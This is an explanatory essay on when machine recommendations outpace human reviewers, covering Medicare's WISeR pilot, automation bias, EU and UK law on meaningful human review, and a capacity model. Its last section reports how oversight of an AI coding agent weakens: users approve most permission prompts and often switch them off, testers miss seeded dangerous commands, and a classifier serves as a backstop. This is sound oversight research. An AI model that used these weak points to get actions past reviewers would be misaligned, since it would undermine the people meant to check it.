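# When AI recommendations outpace human review: review times and limits on the rate of decisions

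## How a machine recommendation becomes a human decision

In human review of machine recommendations, software proposes a decision and a person approves, changes or rejects it. Health insurers use it for treatment requests, social media companies for posts that may break their rules, and some armed forces for choosing targets. The software may be a machine-learning model trained on past cases or a short set of fixed rules. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, covers both kinds. The difference is often slight for the reviewer, who receives a finished conclusion in either case.

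The arrangement has recently spread to AI agents, programs that plan a task and carry it out in several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes approval checkpoints in the software around an agent, which determine how much it can do on its own.

### One request, from clinic to appeal

A pilot programme in American health insurance shows the steps from machine recommendation to human decision. Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally let doctors carry out most procedures without prior approval. On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a six-state trial called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). Private technology companies now check requests for more than a dozen procedures before Medicare agrees to pay.

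Suppose a surgeon in Ohio wants to operate on an arthritic knee. Her office sends the company the diagnosis and procedure codes, recent visit notes, imaging results and treatment history, as listed in CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The company confirms that the patient and the procedure fall within the pilot. Then, under the rules in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (version of May 2026), it uses "enhanced technology" together with clinicians to compare the file with Medicare's coverage criteria. CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, so a request that plainly meets the criteria can pass without anyone reading it, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every refusal before it goes out.

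Doubtful cases reach a clinician's screen, and what the screen displays affects how much work a real check takes. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a confidence score (a figure for the certainty of the model's output), a plain-language summary of the reasoning, and an override button within easy reach. A clinician who sees only the words "criteria not met" can agree with one click, but has to go back to the notes and images to form her own view.

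If the clinician confirms the refusal, the company sends a letter, normally within three days of receiving the request, or two if delay would endanger the patient. The letter must explain the reasons in detail. The surgeon can resubmit any number of times and can ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. She can also operate anyway and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim. The ordinary appeals process opens only after that denial. If the patient gives up on the operation after the first letter, there is no denied claim to appeal, and the clinician who confirmed the refusal is the last person to have reviewed the request.

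A refusal of this kind is an adverse decision, meaning one that harms the person concerned. Removing a post and approving a strike are also adverse decisions. CMS pays the company a quarter of the average spending that each refusal prevents, before several adjustments, and takes the money back if an appeal succeeds. It also audits the companies' decisions and cuts their pay for inaccurate ones.

The three-day deadline has caused problems in practice. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that CMS sent warning letters to four of the six contractors in the pilot's first three months. On February 6, CMS told the New Jersey company that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some of them after 23 days. The letters show that CMS was watching how long patients waited for an answer, but they do not establish that any patient lost necessary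 care. The deadline limits that wait but does not guarantee the clinician a minimum amount of time to review the file.

### Where the person stands

WISeR's rule for refusals puts a "human in the loop", meaning that a refusal has no effect until a person approves it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a study of the US Defense Department's use of AI, distinguishes this from a "human on the loop", who supervises a process that runs without prior approval and can only stop it once it is under way. The safety driver in a self-driving test car is a human on the loop. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone.

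In a third arrangement, called "management by exception", the software settles ordinary cases and passes only the unusual ones to a person. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, studied it in plans for air traffic control that would let aircraft choose more of their own flight path and leave the controller to handle exceptions. It differs from what DiNapoli calls "off the loop", where no human takes part.

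When a person must approve every decision, a shortage of time makes cases pile up or approvals get quicker. When a person can only intervene, the action proceeds unless they stop it, so an overloaded supervisor consents by default. Management by exception can reduce overload by showing a person fewer cases, but it works only as well as the software's choice of exceptions. According to the EDPS, people often wrongly assume that a system will hand over control when it meets a case beyond its competence. Many systems have no mechanism for doing so, even when they register high uncertainty.

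Real institutions mix these arrangements. In WISeR, a clinician must approve each refusal, but approvals may not need human review, so the clinician is in the loop for refusals and handles exceptions in the programme as a whole. The guide *Principles into Practice* says that many people who speak of a human "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. A clear claim would state which decisions a person sees and whether the person acts before or after those decisions take effect.

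### Why institutions want both the machine and the person

The main argument for using software is that it can read every request as it arrives, while a staff of clinicians large enough to do the same would cost much more. CMS expects WISeR to make reviews faster, more accurate and more consistent, and to save money by stopping payments for care that does not meet the rules.

The oldest reason for keeping a person involved is that automation fails in ways its designers did not foresee. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997), a study of air traffic control, argues that the system needs the flexibility of someone with experience and judgment, because no designer can anticipate every situation. Another reason is legal. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for people able to monitor high-risk systems and to detect and address anomalies, and *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) describes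 human review as a premise of much of AI governance. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) points out that law was already shaping these arrangements, often badly, by affecting whether people stay in or leave the loop.

Another reason for human review is to have somebody who answers for the outcome, but that person can take the blame without having had control. M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human in that position, after the part of a car that takes the force of a crash. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) argues that set-ups with human review often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and that a law that overlooks this invites scapegoating.

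An institution buys a recommendation system largely to save time, and every minute of careful review reduces that saving. Crootof and colleagues, in a passage that the EDPS quotes, warn that combining people and software can produce the worst of both, with people too slow for the software and software too fast for people to make informed decisions.

### Errors and overrides

Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 treatment requests arrive and 100 of them fail the coverage criteria. The software recommends refusing 130 requests, of which 80 fail the criteria and 50 meet them. The 50 qualifying requests that it flags are false positives, and the 20 failing requests that it does not flag are false negatives.

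If clinicians see only the 130 flagged requests, they cannot find the 20 that the machine missed, but they can correct the 50 that it flagged wrongly. The override rate is the share of machine recommendations that reviewers reject or change. Clinicians who caught every false positive and made no mistakes of their own would have an override rate of 50 out of 130, or about 38 percent. If they clicked "agree" every time, the rate would be zero, and 50 patients would be wrongly refused with a clinician's approval.

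The override rate alone does not distinguish good review from bad, though. A clinician who overrode 50 of the 130 refusals at random would also have a 38 percent override rate, but on average would leave about 31 wrongful refusals in place and overturn about 31 correct ones. Outside an invented example, nobody has the right answers, which is presumably why the EDPS checklist recommends measuring the error detection rate as well as override frequency.

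A low override rate may mean that the software is nearly always right, that nobody is checking its recommendations, or that reviewers are afraid to overrule it. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used a profiling algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories, each with its own level of support. Advisers had the formal power to change a jobseeker's category. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they also had excessive workloads and little guidance on when to use that power, and some local managers discouraged or forbade changes for fear of scrutiny from above.

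Reviewers who are free to reject a machine's recommendation may still accept it when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. In one experiment, radiologists read mammograms much less accurately when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reasons that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, even if a person signed it. The scholar Ben Wagner has called this "quasi-automation".

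### Bainbridge's observation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with chemical plants, power stations and flight decks. She observed that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and try to remove him, but leave him the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The main one is watching the automatic system in case it goes wrong.

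People are bad at monitoring an automated process. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments dating back to 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who rarely control the process also forget how to do it, and when they have to step in, they lack a feel for its current state. Operators of manual plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel.

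She also argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person and take more factors into account, so the person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. The person can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the institution brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear how the person should judge them. She concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

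Only some of this applies to a clinician with a queue of insurance files. Cases arrive all day and each needs a response, so the vigilance experiments fit her situation only loosely, mainly where wrong recommendations are rare among many right ones. She also doesn't have to keep pace with a reactor, since a refusal can wait an hour, unlike a pressure fault. The argument about speed fits better, and Bainbridge drew a practical consequence from it. If a person must monitor the details, the computer has to make its decisions "using methods and criteria, and at a rate, which the operator can follow", even where that is technically less efficient. Bainbridge also mentioned an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and now had to check the computer as well.

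Institutions rarely adopt software intending to run it only as fast as a person can check its output. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that welfare recipients had reported and issued debt notices where the two disagreed. Staff were formally responsible for validating the notices throughout. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, they had the power and the understanding to override the system, but managers set targets for the number of notices, and many employees passed notices on without proper review.

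When an institution requires a person's approval but does not give that person time to examine the case, it is unclear how much human control remains. This problem drew wide public attention in 2024, when journalists reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds on each target a machine had marked. Reid and colleagues now raise a similar concern about AI agents, fearing that oversight will reach its limit before people can intervene. Naito argues that review becomes nominal, with approvals recorded but no real examination, once the volume of material persistently exceeds what the reviewers can handle.

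## What makes a human review meaningful

A review is meaningful when the reviewer has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and uses them. Sterz and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

Causal power means that the reviewer can influence the system in the ways her task requires. Epistemic access means that she knows enough about the system, its current state, the interventions open to her and their likely effects. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) explains self-control as acting autonomously and keeping one's attention on the task. Fitting intentions mean that she wants to do the job properly.

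Two items on this list implicitly depend on time. Epistemic access does because a reviewer cannot know what a file contains before she has read it, and self-control does because attention runs out. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) make time an explicit requirement in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, a paper on human approval of code written by AI agents. They define a person as having the capacity for a decision if, in the time available, she can work out what went into it, how the system reached its result and how it could fail. She must understand these things well enough to justify holding her responsible. Under this definition, even an expert lacks the capacity if she has no time.

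### What the reviewer needs

The reviewer needs to see the evidence itself, because the machine's account of it can mislead her. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described in short vignettes, some of which came with a machine's recommendation and an explanation. When the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was thin but easy to follow, giving the clinicians a reason to agree but no means to check, they chose significantly less accurately.

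How much time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In an example from the EDPS, confirming that a photograph shows a person driving takes less time than judging from the same photograph whether the driver is committing an offence. The required review time, meaning the time one case needs for the depth of examination that the institution or the law demands, therefore differs between the two tasks even for the same reviewer.

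A competent reviewer understands what the system's output means. Since 2010 the Basque Country's justice system has used a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by an intimate partner. Its developers built it for police officers, and judges later began using it. According to the EDPS, both groups reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the scores, and some followed them without critical evaluation. Judges have the authority to disregard a risk score, but they also need to be able to recognize when it is wrong.

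The opposite failure occurred in England in 2020, when the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades. About 40 percent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm, so its members could not have corrected any grades, however well they understood the model.

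Information, time, competence and authority are each necessary, because a surplus of one does not make up for the lack of another. But they are not sufficient, as Robodebt showed: staff had all the power and understanding they needed, and many still passed debt notices on without a proper check. Sterz and colleagues account for this by adding intentions to their conditions, while the definition at the start of this section requires the reviewer to use what she has.

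A meaningful review is a real examination that can alter the result, but even a competent, careful reviewer who meets every condition can reach the wrong answer. Sterz and colleagues also allow the required level to vary, so oversight that is effective in one setting may fall short in another. A clinician refusing surgery, for example, needs to know more about the case than a moderator removing an obvious advertisement.

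### The reviewer who always agrees and the reviewer who pays for refusing

Accounts of meaningful review often include two other conditions that are harder to state precisely than they seem: a real chance that the review changes the outcome, and freedom from pressure to agree.

Suppose the software recommends 130 refusals in a month and is right about all of them. A skilled clinician reads every file and agrees each time. Her override rate is zero, the same as that of a colleague who clicks "agree" without opening any files. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Her review doesn't meet that definition, because it didn't improve any decisions. Excluding her review seems wrong, because unlike her colleague, she would have overturned a refusal if the file had shown that the patient met the criteria.

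The "real chance" therefore has to mean that the outcome would have changed if the evidence had pointed the other way. A record of past agreement cannot settle whether that is true, but an institution can test it by placing a known mistake, called a seeded error, among the real cases. The skilled clinician should catch it. Her month of agreement may still raise doubts about whether the institution needs her, but that is a question of cost, and the institution knows the software was right about all 130 files only because somebody read them.

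Suppose another clinician reads just as carefully, but gets a bad performance mark each time she overturns a refusal. If she overturns one anyway and her decision stands, her review was meaningful, even though it hurts her performance record. If her manager reverses her decision, she never had the authority to overturn the refusal, even if it was in her job description. If she sees the error but signs the refusal to protect herself, she has examined the case without acting on what she found, so her review did not help the patient.

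A single review can thus be meaningful without freedom from pressure, because some people will put up with punishment. But an institution that relies on review across thousands of cases needs that freedom, since few reviewers will keep overriding recommendations if they are punished for it. The EDPS likewise holds that operators can exercise their power only if they do not fear consequences for overriding. It also notes their particular fear that the machine will later turn out to have been right. A reviewer who wrongly overrules the machine is solely responsible for the mistake, but if she wrongly agrees with it, the mistake is partly the software's.

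Pressure on reviewers can be unspoken. The EDPS reports field experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues with 1,400 hiring and lending professionals. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that was not. The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had told them what those interests were.

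### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, people can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

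A rule that covers only "solely" automated decisions would be easy to evade if any human signature were enough. The EU's data protection regulators therefore say in their guidance that token involvement doesn't count. If an employee routinely applies machine-generated profiles without actually influencing the result, the regulators still treat the decision as solely automated. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

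Neither Article 22 nor the guidance sets a time per case or a limit on a reviewer's workload. The duty to consider all the relevant data implies some minimum, but an institution could dispute what that is. The guidance cites high volume as a possible justification for removing people from the process. For example, a business that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need fully automated sifting to produce a shortlist. By that reasoning, a high volume of cases can help to justify automation under the contract exception, but nothing in the guidance requires the business to slow intake to a pace its staff could handle.

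In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which one organisation produced a score and another took the final decision. SCHUFA is a German company that estimates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to the applicant, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers took the actual decisions.

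The CJEU ruled that Article 22 still covered the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumers' loan applications "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on such a score, calculating it is already an automated decision. Otherwise, it reasoned, companies could get round the law by treating the score only as preparation. The applicant would then have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank generally could not give her one because it lacked the information.

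The judgment does not mention how long bank staff spent on an application or how many they handled. A commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result rests on a factual finding about how banks treated the scores, so a different finding about another scoring system could lead to a different result. The skilled clinician also agreed with the machine almost every time. But the question before the CJEU assumed a lender who relied heavily on the score, and someone who works through each file herself does not rely on the machine in that way, however often the two agree. To distinguish between these reviewers, a court would need evidence about how they worked, and the time they had would be an obvious thing to check.

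### The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act

The UK Parliament has rewritten Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR to include the idea of meaningful review. Under section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since February 5, 2026, a decision counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations declaring that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement.

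Failing the test has milder consequences than under the EU's rule. Organisations may make most significant decisions entirely by automated means if they inform the people affected and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter prohibition mainly protects sensitive information, such as health data. The standard for human involvement is even lower for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if nobody has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An officer who approves every recommendation without reading it has had that opportunity, so those decisions do not count as entirely automated.

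Section 80 does not mention the reviewer's time or workload, although ministers could presumably add either through regulations. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on British practice produced with the law firm Shoosmiths, calls for human review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". "Timely" seems to refer to how soon the affected person gets an answer. An organisation with a fixed staff and a growing queue can most easily give timely answers by spending less time on each case, which makes meaningful and competent review harder.

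### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The test in data protection law is whether a person took part in a decision, while Article 14 of the EU AI Act is mainly about the product that person uses. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider of a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output in any given case. They must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

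Article 14 does not mention time or workload either. A lawyer could argue that a person with a few seconds per case is not "enabled" to interpret the system's output, but the duty falls first on the provider, who builds the system and usually has no say in how many cases a customer gives each employee. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, makes the related criticism that the law concentrates on providers and does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Being aware of automation bias also does little to protect against it when a reviewer has no time to check.

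The article does require a minimum amount of human work in one area, the remote identification of people by their faces or other biometric features. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule at least doubles the number of human checks per match, but it sets no minimum time for each check, and two hurried reviewers may miss the same mistake.

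None of this applies yet. Under a 2026 amendment, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and from August 2, 2028 to AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. Systems already on the market before those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, except that providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

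The EDPS's briefing makes the clearest official demand for review time in this field, telling organisations to give reviewers "appropriate and sufficient time". It also states that it offers no legal interpretation.

### Control without a reviewer, and blame without control

The phrase "meaningful human control" became prominent in treaty talks on autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives a philosophical account of such control with two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and recognises their own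 moral responsibility for its effects.

In the insurance example, the reason that should matter is whether the patient meets the coverage criteria. The arrangement tracks that reason if it approves the operation for patients who meet the criteria and refuses it for everyone else. The skilled clinician who always agrees passes this test easily. A very good program with no reviewer could pass too, because tracking applies to the whole arrangement of people and software and does not require a person to approve each case. On this account, human review is one way of achieving control, and a nominal review adds no control.

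The tracing condition can be met even when a clinician has far too many files and may be unable to answer for any one refusal. The manager who set her caseload knew what the system did and chose how to staff it, so the outcome can be traced to the manager. This puts responsibility closer to the person who could have prevented the problem. But the condition is also rather easy to meet. A well-informed and conscientious person may have designed the arrangement at some point, even though nobody has looked at the file of the patient it refuses. A patient with a right to human intervention under Article 22 is entitled to more than that.

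Elish calls a person who is wrongly blamed a "moral crumple zone". Unlike the crumple zone in a car, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology by leaving the operator to take the blame. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice on the sensors interrupted the airspeed readings, the autopilot disengaged, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. They failed to recognise and correct a stall. Elish argues that people are bad at taking over at the last minute in an emergency, and that designs which depend on such a handover make human performance worse.

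"Pilot error" accurately describes part of that crash, but according to the EDPS, the label often hides poor training, badly designed controls and pressure from the employer. When a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS suggests asking why the system allowed so many alerts to build up, rather than why the controller did not stop the failure. A clinician at a desk does not face an emergency, but she can be in the same position. A wrongful refusal letter has her name on it but doesn't show how long her queue was, which somebody else decided.

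A serious counterargument is that formal approval has value even when the reviewer has barely examined the case. Patients, regulators and courts know whom to ask when someone has signed, and the institution cannot claim that the computer made the decision. A reviewer who knows she may have to defend a decision also has a reason to stop at cases that look odd, even if she cannot read everything.

Naito considers a stronger defence of nominal oversight, that it is acceptable if the AI makes fewer errors than people do. He answers that where errors cause severe harm, the number of failures matters, not the rate. If a system goes from 1,000 decisions with a 4 percent error rate to 3,000 with a 2 percent rate, wrong decisions rise from 40 to 60. This answer works where volume grows quickly, but it is weaker where the number of cases is roughly fixed, as with a stable population of patients, because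 a more accurate machine would then reduce the harm. Naito limits his argument to fields such as patent applications and court filings, where anyone can submit more.

Romanchuk and Bondar dispute the assumption that a signature assigns responsibility. They use the term "responsibility vacuum" for a decision that has taken effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it. The vacuum is not visible in the approval record, which looks the same whether or not the reviewer examined anything. They argue from definitions, without measurements, and their argument depends on the view that people cannot be responsible for what they had no chance to understand. Courts and employers sometimes hold people responsible in such cases anyway, which creates moral crumple zones.

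They propose that if nobody can answer for each decision, the organisation should assign responsibility for a whole batch of decisions or for the system. A manager who signs for a month of refusals, unlike a clinician who signs for one, can hire more clinicians or send them fewer files.

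## When recommendations exceed review capacity

A manager can calculate how many clinicians a given number of files requires. Naito writes the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C. V is the recommendation throughput, the number of machine recommendations that reach human reviewers in a given period. L is the required review time for one case. C is the review capacity, the total reviewer time available in that period for work at the required depth. If V × L is larger than C, the reviewers cannot give every case the time it needs, however conscientious they are.

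A reviewer who has six productive hours a day and needs ten minutes for each case can review 36 cases a day. If the software produces 1,000 recommendations a day, reviewing them all would take 10,000 minutes, or about 28 reviewers working full days. A single reviewer who had to decide all 1,000 in one day would have 21.6 seconds for each.

In real queues, some files take two minutes and others an hour, and they do not arrive evenly. A reviewer who receives an average of 36 cases a day may get 45 on Monday and 27 on Tuesday. If she clears her queue by Tuesday lunchtime, she cannot save the spare afternoon for the next busy day. Capacity therefore has to be somewhat larger than the average load.

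### What gives way

If the reviewer spends ten minutes on every case, a backlog forms even at 40 cases a day, because she can finish only 36. After 250 working days, 1,000 files are waiting, and a new file waits about 28 working days for review. Backlogs are at least easy to notice, because applicants complain and anyone can count the files, as CMS did when it found 459 cases awaiting a letter at its New Jersey contractor.

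The institution could instead have the reviewer examine 36 of the 1,000 cases properly and let the software decide the other 964, so that no decision is late. This may be a sensible policy where mistakes do little harm, and the institution at least knows which cases a person has seen. But if the law requires a person to approve every adverse decision, the institution is openly breaking it.

A reviewer can meet both the deadline and the approval rule by spending less time on each file. If she signs 1,000 files on time, a manager or a court will see nothing suspicious in the approval records. She knows about the problem, but reporting it would mean admitting that she signed files without reading them.

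Thin review is the hardest of these failures to detect, but it may catch more errors than some of the others. Suppose a ten-minute review catches 80 percent of the errors in a file. A reviewer who picks 36 of the 1,000 files at random and spends ten minutes on each will catch about 3 percent of all the errors. Glancing at every file for 21.6 seconds takes the same total time, and it catches more errors if each glance finds even 5 percent of those in the file.

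The two main theoretical accounts differ on whether a glance can do that. In Naito's account, the chance of catching an error declines as capacity covers a smaller share of the load. Romanchuk and Bondar argue that below some minimum time per decision, the reviewer cannot reconstruct what she is approving, and her check stops working altogether. They don't estimate this minimum, which they expect to vary with the difficulty of the decision and the reviewer's expertise and tools. Both accounts could be right about different errors. For example, a glance may be enough to notice that a file contains another patient's scan, but not to notice that the software has misread a scan.

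### The errors that get through

Naito's formula for the number of undetected errors in a period is V × p × (1 − d), where p is the probability that a recommendation is wrong and d is the probability that the reviewer detects the error. The reviewer catches V × p × d errors. The table applies both formulas to the single reviewer over 100 working days, with invented values for p and d.

| | 36 cases a day | 1,000 cases a day |
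|---|---|---|
| Cases in 100 days | 3,600 | 100,000 |
| Wrong recommendations (p = 5%) | 180 | 5,000 |
| Chance of catching each one (d) | 80% | 10% |
| Errors caught | 144 | 500 |
| Errors missed | 36 | 4,500 |

The number of missed errors rises 125-fold, and nobody sees them. A manager who counts corrections sees them rise from 144 to 500 and may conclude that the reviewer has become more productive. The override rate drops from 4 percent to 0.5 percent, which the manager could easily mistake for an improvement in the software. Naito argues that institutions respond to the errors they observe, which are only the ones somebody caught.

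More accurate software would help, but in this example its error rate would have to fall from 5 percent to 0.04 percent to bring the missed errors back down to 36 if the reviewer still catches only one error in ten. Naito adds that reviewers check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain, so the detection rate d may fall along with the error rate p.

### Why hiring falls behind

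An institution that notices the problem will probably hire more reviewers. Naito's Proposition 1 concerns how long that works. In it, capacity grows linearly because the institution adds the same number of reviewers every year, but the load, V × L, compounds. If the number of cases (V) rises by 18 percent a year and the time each one needs (L) rises by 10 percent, the load rises by about 30 percent a year (1.18 × 1.10 ≈ 1.30).

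Suppose an institution starts with 100 hours of review capacity a day and only 50 hours of work. Its load grows by 30 percent a year, and it hires enough people to add 15 hours of daily capacity each year.

| Year | Load (hours a day) | Capacity (hours a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 65 | 115 |
| 2 | 85 | 130 |
| 3 | 110 | 145 |
| 4 | 143 | 160 |
| 5 | 186 | 175 |
| 10 | 689 | 250 |

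The load overtakes capacity after about 4.7 years. To find this moment for any starting point, call the growth rate of the load g, and let a be the capacity added each year as a fraction of the starting capacity. Let s be the starting slack, meaning capacity divided by load, which is 2 in the example. After t years the load has multiplied by (1 + g)^t and capacity by (1 + at), so they are equal when

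(1 + g)^t = s(1 + at).

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t × ln(1 + g) = ln(s) + ln(1 + at).

The left side rises in a straight line over time, while the right side rises ever more slowly. The left side starts below the right because the institution began with spare capacity. The two sides therefore cross exactly once. More slack or faster hiring delays the crossing but cannot prevent it.

Extra capacity delays the crossing only briefly. Without any hiring, the crossing comes after ln(s) / ln(1 + g) years. At 30 percent annual growth, doubling capacity therefore adds ln(2) / ln(1.3), or about 2.6 years, which is the time the load takes to double. An institution with 28 reviewers would need 28 more for the first 2.6 years and another 56 for the next 2.6. Even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would postpone the crossing by only 11.4 years.

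Slowing the load's growth has a larger effect. Halving the growth rate from 30 to 15 percent a year multiplies the time until the load exceeds capacity by about 1.9 if capacity is constant. If the load stops growing before it reaches capacity, it never exceeds it. Naito draws on this result in proposing a cap on the load admitted to review. The other way to keep the load within capacity is to increase the staff by at least the same percentage each year as the load. At 30 percent a year, 28 reviewers would have to become about 386 within a decade.

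Naito concedes that the mathematics is elementary, but he points out that oversight laws such as Article 14 take no account of it.

### How far the growth argument reaches

Naito calls V × L ≤ C "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity". He has not measured any institution's capacity, and he has no direct evidence that the time needed per case is growing. There is better evidence that volume is growing. He cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which authors who adopted large language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on their field and background. He also reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the jump to AI-assisted drafting.

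Those are sudden increases, and nobody knows whether they will repeat each year. Naito considers overall growth of 10 to 27 percent a year plausible, but not established, while adoption spreads. He ran a simulation that drew volume growth from this range and assumed that the time per case grows by 10 to 40 percent a year. In the median run, simulated institutions that relied only on hiring and better tools exceeded their capacity in year five. That result follows from the assumed ranges and is not a forecast for any real office.

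The growth argument also applies only where errors can do severe or irreversible harm, no mechanical test can establish whether an output is correct, a person or the deploying organisation answers for mistakes, and anyone may submit. AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff does not meet the last condition because the hospital controls its caseload, and Naito accepts that better supervision may keep pace in that setting.

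Even if none of these conditions hold, one reviewer with 1,000 ten-minute cases in a day is overloaded, whatever the field and whether or not the number will be higher next year. But the remedy may be much simpler where the institution controls the volume. An army that runs its own targeting software can set it to produce fewer recommendations. A health insurer has less control, because its volume depends on how many patients need treatment, and doctors who use AI to write requests could resubmit refused ones with almost no effort. Social media companies are closest to the open submission that Naito has in mind, although wrongly removing a post seldom does the severe harm that his argument also requires.

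### Agents that ask for permission

Programming provides unusually detailed figures on what happens when people get too many approval requests, because the software that asks for permission can also record the answer. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

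Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* quotes an early Anthropic figure that users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, but they at least suggest that people read the plans.

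Anthropic also tested whether people catch a bad request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143 (13.6 percent) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

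The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose own files are at risk, and the detection rate in real use may be higher. The study environment does not explain the decline over a session as easily. Anthropic does not describe any time limit on the testers' answers, and reading one command takes seconds. Their attention seems to have declined through repetition, as in the vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited. Keeping V × L below C may therefore not be enough, because review can become nominal even when an institution gives its reviewers enough hours, if their work consists of agreeing all day.

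Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either bypassed Claude Code's permission requests or told it to stop asking before running shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. A separate program, called a classifier, examines each action and blocks any that looks destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. In the experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 percent). The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed, so as a second check they would have stopped about one in twenty of those.

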